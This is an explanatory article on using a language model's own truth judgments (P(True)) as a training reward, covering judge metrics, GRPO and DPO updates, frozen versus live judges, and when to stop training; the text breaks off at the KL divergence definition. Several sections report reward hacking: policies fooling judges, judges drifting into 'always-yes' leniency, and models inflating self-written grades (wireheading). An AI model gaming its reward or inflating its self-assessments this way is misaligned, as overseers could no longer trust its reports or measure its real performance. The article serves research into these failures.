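# Whether training a language model against its own truth judgments corrupts those judgments

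## What it means to train a model on its own truth judgments

Developers refine a language model after its initial training by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, usually comes from a person's preference, an answer key, or a program that runs tests on code, but it can also come from the model itself. In that case, a developer shows the model a question with a finished answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "true" as the reward. Researchers call this probability P(True).

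The same model serves as both the *policy*, which writes answers and is changed by training, and the *judge*, which scores those answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using its own reply to "Is the answer correct?" as the only reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, but when they kept training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Anyone who runs such training needs to know whether such a collapse starts in the answers, the judge, or both.

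### Reading P(True) from the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, turned this into a truth score with a prompt of the following form:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed Answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
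 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The prompt breaks off where the verdict should begin, so the next token ought to be one of the two options. Suppose the model gives (A) a probability of 0.18 and (B) a probability of 0.54, with the remaining 0.28 spread over other tokens. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, ignore the other tokens and divide:

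$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)} = \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.54} = 0.25$$

The judge assigns Venus a 25% probability of being correct. The right answer is Mercury. The prompt doesn't identify who wrote the proposed answer, and Kadavath and colleagues point out that a language model has no explicit way to tell its own text from someone else's.

Small differences between implementations matter once the model's judgment is used as a reward. Rentschler and Roberts use the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which makes the reward more sensitive to changes at low probabilities. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds almost six times as much reward as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

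### Measuring a judge on ten answers

Suppose a policy answers ten questions and its judge scores each answer. The ground truth, meaning correctness established without the judge, comes from an answer key that the judge never sees. The judge accepts an answer when P(True) is at least 0.5.

| Answer | P(True) | Accepted? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes | yes |
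| 3 | 0.94 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.88 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.85 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.80 | yes | no |
| 8 | 0.70 | yes | no |
| 9 | 0.40 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | no |

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct, here 4 of 10. The judge accepts 8 of 10, so the *judge-truth gap*, the share accepted minus the share correct, is 40 percentage points. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 4 of 4, or 1. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 4 of 6, or 0.67. *Discrimination* is how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures it as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.33 here. The gap does not measure discrimination. If half of all answers are correct and the judge accepts each answer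 at random with probability one half, the gap is zero on average even though the judge does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Unlike Zhou's measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) doesn't depend on the acceptance threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The correct answer scores lower in only two of them, because answers 4 and 5 both score below the wrong answer 3, so the AUC is 22/24, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

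*Calibration* is agreement between stated probability and frequency, so about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. This judge's scores are much too high. Its eight accepted answers average 0.88, but only half of them are correct. The scores still rank the answers in nearly the right order, so raising the threshold to 0.87 keeps all four correct answers and reduces the number of wrong answers accepted from four to one. A judge can also have the opposite fault. If it gave all ten answers in this table a score of 0.4, it would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell any two apart.

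### How good the judgments are before training

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the answer options came from existing multiple-choice tests, calibration improved with size, and the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. The models were worse at judging their own answers: with no worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigned to its answer being correct, was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding worked examples improved calibration much more than AUC. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking it to judge one of them also helped, especially on short-answer tasks.

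Even so, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap was wider in larger models.

Kapikiran and colleagues found no such growth in AUC. They compared five models on three sets of questions, from general knowledge to medical entrance exams. Each model's best AUC fell within a narrow range, although smaller models were less accurate. With the plain P(True) prompt, AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.57 to 0.67 for the far smaller Ministral-3-3B, which had the higher AUC on two of the three sets.

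Each model judged only its own answers, so this does not show that the small model would judge the same answers equally well. Kadavath and colleagues had found that judges of every size can more easily sort right from wrong answers when the answers come from smaller models, so the small model may have had an easier task. The newer figures do show that an untrained judge can be weak. At an AUC of 0.65, if you pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the wrong one gets the higher score about a third of the time.

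### Three ways a score can steer a model

The simplest method, **best-of-n**, changes no weights. The model writes n answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Kapikiran and colleagues did this with four answers per question, and GPT-4.1 got 72.0% of the TruthfulQA questions right, against 65.0% when it wrote a single answer. But choosing the answer the model had given the highest probability while writing it, without asking about truth, reached 71.9%, so the judge added only 0.1 percentage points over that method on this test.

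**Preference training.** A model's scores can be used to choose the pairs of preferred and rejected answers for *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them by P(True), and labelled the top fraction preferred and the rest rejected. If three of ten answers are preferred, one prompt yields up to 21 pairs. For long texts such as biographies, they had another model split each text into single claims and averaged P(True) over the claims.

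The training method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which replaced reinforcement learning with a simple loss on such pairs. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the policy, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair scored 0.91 and 0.90 counts as much as a pair scored 0.99 and 0.05.

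**Reinforcement learning.** Here the policy writes new answers at every step and trains on their scores at once. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of answers to one question and converts each reward r into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage depends entirely on how its score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Four answers with P(True) of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their advantages are roughly +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. The update makes every token of the first two answers more likely and every token of the last two less likely. It reinforces the 0.8 answer even if that answer is wrong. A penalty keeps the policy near a reference model.

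Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between scores, so scores of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 produce advantages about as large as those above. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the mean but leave out the division, because it biases training according to how difficult each question is.

All three methods compare answers to the same question. If the judge adds 0.2 to every score, the best-of-n choice, the DPO pairs and the GRPO advantages don't change, so poor calibration of that kind does no direct harm to training, though it misleads anyone who reads the average score as an estimate of accuracy. Ranking errors directly affect the weight updates. An AUC computed over many questions can hide these errors, because a judge that gives high scores on easy questions and low scores on hard ones will have a good AUC even if it cannot rank four answers to one question.

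### Why anyone would use such a reward

Labels are expensive because experts have to write answer keys in mathematics, and a checker for code needs thorough tests and somewhere to run them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable labels become harder to get as models reach or pass human expertise in a field. By contrast, a question such as "Is the answer correct?" takes no effort to write and fits any subject.

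The other reason is that checking can be easier than solving. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three versions of this idea: a model may recognise a fact it cannot recall, check a solution it could not have found, or prefer prose better than it can write. They tested the factual version by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. In every family, the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to produce facts more than their ability to verify them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real data such as share prices and basketball scores.

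That advantage has limits that matter for training. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but went on accepting it alongside the new one. Their measure of verification also depends on which wrong answers the judge has to reject, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A policy trained on the judge's scores moves toward wrong answers that are hard for the judge to reject, so a test on ordinary mistakes made before training may overestimate the judge's accuracy. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) also found that getting better at generating answers does not by itself make a model better at verifying its own answers, even on the same task, so the judge won't necessarily keep up as the policy improves.

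### Two other rewards a model can give itself

P(True) is often discussed alongside experiments with other rewards that need no labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards agreement. The model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the provisional label, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. Suppose six attempts give 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, and the correct answer is 15. The three attempts that gave 12 earn 1, and the two correct attempts earn 0. A judge asked about each answer separately could still score 15 above 12, but a vote always favors the most common answer. Voting also requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, which rules out most essays and explanations.

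In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for certainty. At each token of an answer, they measure how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. They average this distance over the answer and use the result, which they call self-certainty, as the reward. An answer therefore earns a high reward when the model strongly favored some tokens over others as it wrote, and the model is never asked whether the answer is true.

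He et al. group agreement and certainty as "intrinsic" rewards and argue that both amplify whatever the model already preferred. They class self-verification separately because it relies on the difference between checking an answer and producing one. A collapse under majority voting is therefore only indirect evidence about P(True). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training works as unsettled for label-free rewards as a whole.

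### Fooling and judge drift

Reward can rise while accuracy stays flat or falls in two ways. The policy may find wrong answers that an unchanged judge accepts, which is called *fooling*. The term is not meant to imply intention, since training reinforces whatever scores well, and some wrong answers score well. Alternatively, the judge may change and score the same answers less accurately than before, which is called *judge drift*.

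A judge can drift even when nobody is trying to train it. GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and never adjusts the weights to make the judge more generous toward a given answer. But if the policy and judge share weights, every update that changes how the model writes can also change how it replies to "Is the answer correct?". A *live judge*, the current policy scoring its own work, can therefore drift, while a *frozen judge*, a saved copy that receives no updates, cannot. Best-of-n changes no weights, so it cannot cause drift, but the highest-scoring of many answers may still be a wrong one that the judge overrates.

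A developer who keeps a copy of the original judge can split any rise in reward into two parts. Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 under a live judge, and the original judge gives the new answers 0.75. Then 0.15 of the rise comes from different answers and 0.15 from a different judge. Neither number proves damage, because the new answers may be better and the new judge may be right to score them higher. The developer needs ground truth to tell whether the answers have improved or only score higher, and whether the judge has improved or drifted.

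Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, ran this comparison on a model that generates images and judges whether they match the prompt. They trained it once with a frozen judge and once with a judge that shared the trained weights. Even with the frozen judge, fooling lowered the model's score on GenEval, an independent test of whether images match their prompts, by 7.6 points. To look for drift, they collected pairs of good and bad images before training and had the judge rescore them at every checkpoint. The frozen judge's AUC on these pairs stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. Language models may not behave the same way, since Rentschler and Roberts saw little difference in accuracy between a live judge and a frozen one on school mathematics.

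## Choosing a frozen judge, a live judge or a self-written grade

A developer who uses a model's own judgment as a reward has to decide which weights produce the score and which text the training changes. In two of the three common arrangements, a judge, either frozen or live, answers a separate question. In the third, the policy grades its own answer after writing it, and this *self-written grade* is the reward.

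| | Frozen judge | Live judge | Self-written grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the score | saved copy | current policy | current policy |
| Source of the score | reply to a separate question | reply to a separate question | text the policy writes after its answer |
| Text that training makes more or less likely | the answer | the answer | the answer and the grade |
| Can the score of a fixed answer change? | no | yes | yes |

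A frozen judge doesn't always need a second copy of the model in memory. Developers often train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights alone. Chen and Pan got both of their judges from one model with an adapter. The judge was live when they kept the adapter on for scoring and frozen when they switched it off. The policy trained the same adapters in both runs, so the runs differed only in the weights used for scoring.

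### Two ways to raise the expected score

Suppose one set of weights θ both writes and judges. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let R_θ(x,y) be the score it gives that answer. The expected score is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, R_\theta(x,y)$$

The weights appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient is

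$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\underbrace{R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x)}_{\text{answer term}} + \underbrace{\nabla R_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{leniency term}}\big]$$

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any reward that depends on the policy's own weights, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms. The answer term makes high-scoring answers more likely, while the leniency term raises the scores of answers without changing the answers themselves.

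Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its judge scores correct answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3. The expected score is 0.54. If the policy improves to 50%, the expected score rises to 0.60. It also rises to 0.60 if the policy stays at 40% and the judge adds 0.06 to both scores, so the expected score alone doesn't show which change occurred.

When the reward is the log-probability of "Yes", the leniency term is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on a dataset that labels every answer the policy writes "Yes", right or wrong. A term of this kind isn't harmful in itself. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept it in their training, but they scored reference answers from the dataset, so it taught the model correct answers. With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 17% to 41% on the MATH benchmark. The term becomes a problem when the scored text is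 "Yes", because that label is right for only some answers.

Another problem with training on the full gradient is that the leniency term would push hardest towards "Yes" on the answers where the judge gives "Yes" the lowest probability. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the derivative of log P(Yes) with respect to the model's raw score for "Yes" is 1 − P(Yes). The push is therefore 0.1 for an answer that the judge scores at 0.9, and 0.8 for an answer at 0.2.

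### What the usual update leaves out

Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't follow the full gradient. The training program asks the judge for its scores, stores them as plain numbers, and then differentiates only the log-probabilities of the answers. Researchers call this a *stop-gradient* on the reward. The loss that Rentschler and Roberts use has this form, even though their main experiment has a live judge. Leaving aside a correction for answers sampled from slightly older weights, their update follows

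$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x), \qquad A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

The leniency term is gone. The table below compares the two for four answers to one question, with advantages computed using P(True) as the reward. The last column shows the push that the leniency term would add if the reward were log P(Yes).

| P(True) | Advantage | Advantage after adding 0.05 to every score | Push towards "Yes" from the leniency term |
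|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.8 |

The mean score rises from 0.55 to 0.60 after the change, so subtracting the mean removes the extra 0.05 exactly. The spacing between the scores still matters. A pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) rewarded a model according to a judgment about who wrote a text. Switching the reward from the probability to its logarithm raised the mean accuracy gain from 9.0 to 13.3 points, with one random seed.

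With a logarithmic reward, adding 0.05 to each probability changes the advantages slightly, because it raises low probabilities by a larger proportion. The best answer's advantage falls from 0.64 to 0.58, and the worst answer's moves from −0.86 to −0.76. The advantages of all the answers still sum to zero, and the update doesn't reward the general rise.

All this assumes that the code blocks gradients through the judge's scores. If a developer forgets the stop-gradient and differentiates the product of advantage and log-probability, the update gains an extra term that raises the judge's scores for answers to which the policy assigns a higher log-probability than the group average, and lowers them for the others. This would train the judge to give higher scores to whatever the policy already tends to write, which is arguably worse than general leniency because it changes how the answers are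 ranked. Anyone who sets up a live judge should check that the program computes scores with gradients switched off.

### Does shared training prefer a laxer judge?

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B to follow instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word the answer must avoid. The model being trained also judged each answer against a checklist, item by item, and the reward rose with the share of items passed. Accuracy on IFEval, a test that grades such instructions by fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". One of their two explanations is that shared weights allow the reward to rise through better answers or laxer verdicts, and that "ordinary policy optimization has no reason to prefer task improvement over reward inflation".

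That is true of the expected score as an objective, as the example with 0.54 and 0.60 shows, but not of the GRPO update, which Dash and colleagues used. A GRPO update on the answers contains only the answer term, so it favors answers that score well against others in their group but doesn't favor a laxer judge. The verdicts in their training were also sampled text that a program converted to yes or no, so no derivative could have passed through them. Training could reward leniency directly only if it also trained the model on the verdict tokens with the same reward.

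It is unclear whether that happened in the failed run. A caption describes the generator and verifier as "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which suggests it might have. But the pseudocode for the full method applies the checklist reward to the answers and gives the verdicts separate rewards.

An always-yes judge also doesn't explain why IFEval fell by 19 points. If the judge passes every item for every answer in a group, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Dash and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so nothing else in the generator's objective would change the weights, and training would stall. Most of the damage must therefore have come while scores still differed, either because the policy found wrong answers that the judge passed or because the judge had begun to rank answers badly. The fall in IFEval doesn't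 show which of these happened.

Their other explanation is that a judge is likely to be overconfident about answers that the same model finds easy to write. This applies to a frozen copy too. When they used the initial policy as a fixed judge, IFEval was 73.83% after 200 steps, against 73.89% at the start, so the frozen judge didn't help but did no visible harm. This is some evidence that sharing weights made things worse, although the frozen run was only half as long.

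Chen and Pan describe the update more accurately. They write that when the reward's gradient is stopped, a shared judge moves "only as a side effect of the generator update", and no term raises a candidate's reward by moving the judge. They studied an image generator, but this point follows from the formula, so it also holds for a language model. They also distinguish between a change in the judge's scores, which any shared update will probably cause, and a loss of ranking ability, which is the actual harm.

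A side effect can still reinforce itself. Suppose an update raises the score of the worst answer in the table from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the other three alone. The mean becomes 0.70, and that answer's advantage goes from −0.35 to +0.10, so the next update makes the answer more likely. The uneven leniency has changed what the policy learns to write, even though no gradient was aimed at making the judge lenient.

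*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies an extreme case of such feedback, in which the reward for an answer is the policy's own probability of giving it. Training treats this reward as a constant when computing the gradient. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.38, so the most likely answer has an advantage of 0.12. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, that answer's advantage grows to about 0.16 because the policy already favored it. Hwang and Hwang prove that, with too little exploration, the policy commits to the answer that was most likely at the outset, right or wrong, from almost every starting point, even though no gradient passes through the reward.

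P(True) is less directly tied to the policy, because making an answer more likely doesn't automatically make the model more likely to call it correct. The collapse that Hwang and Hwang derive therefore doesn't carry over directly. How far training moves the judgment depends on how much answering and judging share inside the network, and developers have to measure that. Rentschler and Roberts got similar results with live and frozen judges, which suggests that the movement can be small.

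### Choosing between the frozen and the live judge

A frozen judge rules out drift and makes results easier to interpret. If the average score rises on the same questions, the answers must have changed. With a live judge, the rise could also come from a change in the judge, and the developer needs a saved copy of the earlier judge to check. This is a good reason to use a frozen judge for a first run.

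A policy can still learn to fool a frozen judge. Chen and Pan also found that their frozen judge became less reliable as the policy's images moved away from those the policy produced before training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, cites an experiment with self-certainty, which rewards a model for confidence in its own text. The policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while a live scorer held up for 150 steps. The survey also notes that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere, so the live scorer may only have delayed the problem.

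A live judge and a frozen judge can also be combined. Chen and Pan updated the judge along with the policy for 250 steps and then froze it, so the frozen copy reflected some of the policy's early change.

### When the verdict itself is trained

A developer can bring the leniency term back without meaning to. Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and a training program may include that text in the loss alongside the answer. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, give the gradient for two outputs of one model that share a reward. In their work, one output is the model's response to a request and the other is its own description of how it handles such requests. If the second output is instead a verdict v on answer y, the gradient becomes

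$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(v|x,y)\big)\, R\big]$$

Let R be 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The part of the update that contains v then reinforces "Yes" each time the model outputs it, regardless of the answer. Averaged over many verdicts, this part is exactly the gradient of P(Yes), which is the leniency term again. In this case the update does reward a laxer verdict as directly as a better answer, as *Soft-SVeRL* claims.

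Subtracting the group mean removes this effect only when all the verdicts in a group agree. Otherwise, "Yes" verdicts get positive advantages and "No" verdicts get negative ones.

Pres and colleagues also use one-sided versions of the gradient, which train one output and leave the other out of the loss. They suggest this for cases where a developer wants to change a model's behaviour without letting its stated principles drift. With a judge, this means leaving every token of the judging text out of the loss. The verdict can still change as a side effect, but the training no longer rewards the model for saying "Yes".

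A developer can instead reward a verdict for matching a correctness label, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does, so that a "Yes" to a wrong answer earns nothing. *V₁* (2026) does something similar for code, using labels from running tests. It also reports that if the verifier trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the generator may start to produce empty programs, because they are easy to mark as wrong and the verifier gets a high reward for doing so. Rewarding accurate verdicts therefore protects against leniency, but it can favor answers that are easy to judge when the same model generates and judges them. Dash and colleagues also discourage leniency by adding a penalty for "Yes" verdicts on some failed answers.

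### Grades that the policy writes itself

With a self-written grade, the policy produces an answer y and then a grade g, and training uses g as the reward. Both are part of the trained output, so with a baseline b the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g - b)\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y|x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(g|x,y)\big)\big]$$

Treating the reward as a constant doesn't help here, because the grade is also an action. If the policy gives the same wrong answer four times and grades it 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the advantages are the same as in the table: +0.35, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.35. Because the answers are identical, their contributions to the update cancel, leaving only those of the grades. The update therefore teaches the model to write 0.9 after that answer but nothing about the question.

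Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that inflation is the best strategy in such a setup. *Wireheading* means raising a reward by manipulating its measurement instead of doing the task. Their lemma assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and an action a_w that always earns an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the task. Every honest action earns at most r_task on average, where r_task is below 1. Under these assumptions, the manipulating action is better than any honest one in every state s:

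$$Q^*(s, a_w) > Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for all } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{task}} \text{ and all } \gamma \in [0,1)$$

Q* is the total reward expected from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

The proof compares constant manipulation with taking one honest step first. A policy that always takes the manipulating action a_w earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. An honest step followed by the best possible future earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Constant manipulation therefore earns at least 1 − r_task more. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, it earns 10, while taking one honest step first earns at most 9.8. When the model writes its own grade, the manipulating action is to write any answer and give it a 1.

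The lemma follows almost immediately from its assumptions, and it describes the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. The incentive to inflate grades is 1 − r_task, so it is largest on tasks where an honest model would have to give itself low grades. A model that gets nearly everything right can grade itself honestly and lose almost no reward. The lemma applies to a frozen or live judge only if the policy can find some text that gets a "Yes" after any answer.

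#### The experiment

Africa and Ting then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In *Control*, the reward was an external measure of accuracy and the model wrote no grade. In *Honest*, the model wrote a grade, but the reward was still the external measure. In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade was the reward. *Honest* and *Selfgrade* used the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

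The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. For the summaries, accuracy was a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each example came up about five times. The update combined the log-probabilities of the answer and the grade, as in the formula above, and used a running average of past rewards as its baseline.

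The result was clearest on summarization, where Llama's reward in *Selfgrade* rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In *Control*, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarization when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't.

So about 60% of the inflation occurred without any reward for it. In the *Honest* condition, the reward for an answer doesn't depend on the grade that follows, so on average the update doesn't favor high or low grades. The 0.55 probably reflects overconfidence the model already had and a mismatch of scales. A sound summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so even a reasonable grade can look inflated.

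The other 0.37 is the better estimate of what the reward added, but only part of it comes from higher grades. If accuracy in the *Honest* run was close to the 0.20 in *Control*, the average grade in *Honest* was about 0.75. In *Selfgrade* it was about 0.95. On these figures, rewarding the grade raised it by roughly 0.2 and lowered accuracy by roughly 0.15.

On film reviews, inflation in *Selfgrade* was only about 0.20. In the *Honest* condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. This fits the lemma, since the incentive is smaller where honest grades would be high. Africa and Ting offer the related explanation that, on an ambiguous task, a guaranteed top grade looks better from early in training.

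Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades and still reached an accuracy of 0.75. In *Selfgrade*, a correct answer earns extra reward only if the model grades correct answers higher, so much of that accuracy may be ability Mistral had before training. For the same reason, the design gives little support to Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat inflation and real performance as two sources of reward that add up.

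This small experiment used two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 100 examples per task. It shows that 500 rounds can be enough for a model to find the inflated grade, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a much larger model would do so, or what happens later in a run. In the discussion under *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a forum post about the work, a reader asked whether Llama had begun to learn arithmetic near the end of its run. The post's author replied that the rise was within wide error bands, and guessed that the gradient on the grade would vanish once grades reached their maximum, leaving only what remained of the gradient on the answer. This guess is consistent with the formula, because when every grade is near 1, the baseline is too, and g − b is close to zero. The policy then has almost no signal to correct whatever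 it has learned.

#### Rewarding accurate grades

A developer who needs the policy to write its own grade can reward the grade for being accurate rather than for being high. One such reward is −(g − c)², the negative of the *Brier score*, where g is the grade and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when the grade equals the true probability that the answer is correct. If that probability is 60%, a grade of 0.6 earns −0.24 on average and a grade of 1 earns −0.40. *SanSi* (2026) uses a different reward with the same target, for a model that assigns a probability to each of several options. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the probability the model gave to the option it chose, and the paper shows that the expected update follows the Brier score. Both rewards require a correctness label for every grade they train.

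## Deciding how long to train

A judge's reward can be useful early in a training run and harmful later, even if the judge hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to decide when to stop training, but the reward doesn't indicate when.

### A gain and a collapse on school mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on its own judgments. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems with whole-number answers. The model wrote six solutions to each problem and put the final number of each in a box. A program extracted that number, and the live judge received the problem, the solution and the number before giving its verdict. A control run used the same optimizer and number of updates, but its reward was 1 if the number matched the answer key and 0 otherwise.

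Both runs rose from about 30% to above 90%. Over six repetitions the two curves stayed close together throughout, so the answer key added almost nothing during this rise. Part of the gain may come from formatting. Answers outside the box counted as wrong, and the judge was instructed to treat them as incorrect, so the policy could score better by boxing answers it could already work out. The experiment doesn't separate this from better arithmetic.

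Accuracy collapsed while the reward rose when Rentschler and Roberts repeated the self-judged run and continued far past the point where accuracy had levelled off. With a live judge, either fooling or drift could explain this. But accuracy also peaked and then declined under two frozen judges from other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so fooling alone is enough to produce the pattern.

A late fall in accuracy can have causes other than the judge. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) documents a model whose accuracy rose and then collapsed when it trained on a pass-or-fail code grader, with no self-judgment involved. On GSM8K, however, the evidence suggests that the judge's reward caused the fall, because accuracy held steady in a long run where the judge was given the true answer on 10% of the prompts.

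### Lighter training on a model's own confidence

Earlier experiments optimized much less against the model's own judgments and reported mostly gains. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had 7-billion-parameter Llama models write short biographies and answer medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims and turned each claim into a question. Llama-1-7B answered every question 20 times, and the share of its most common answer served as its confidence in the claim. In each DPO pair, the preferred text was the one with the higher average confidence. Zhang and colleagues used a similar procedure with P(True) as the score.

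The table gives the percentage of claims that an automatic fact-checker found correct, before and after one round of training on Llama-2-7B.

| Experiment | Score used to build the pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | agreement among 20 answers | 70.1 | 84.6 |
| Tian and colleagues, medical questions | agreement among 20 answers | 63.5 | 70.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, biographies | P(True) | 40.5 | 42.7 |
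| Zhang and colleagues, biographies | P(True) after tuning the judge | 40.5 | 46.5 |

The percentages reflect changes in the numbers of both correct and wrong claims. In Tian and colleagues' biographies, the average number of wrong claims fell from 5.2 to 2.1, and the average number of correct ones fell from 12.2 to 11.3. The model had mostly learned to leave out doubtful claims. Zhang and colleagues found that plain P(True) was overconfident. They got the larger gain only after using labeled answers to other questions to train the judge to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model trained with that judge wrote more correct claims than the original model (12.1 against 8.8), but also more wrong ones (14.4 against 12.7).

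The pressure was light because the model wrote all its training answers beforehand and the judge scored them once, so no new kind of wrong answer could earn a reward during training. Later work doesn't support the conclusion that preference training is safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods also improve a policy at first and then make it worse as it moves further from its starting point. The results from 2023 and 2024 establish that a model's confidence contains a usable signal, but they don't establish how long a model can train on that signal before it becomes unreliable.

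### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The number of training steps is a poor measure of pressure, because a step can be large or small. Researchers usually measure how far the policy's answers have diverged from those of the starting model, with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right]$$

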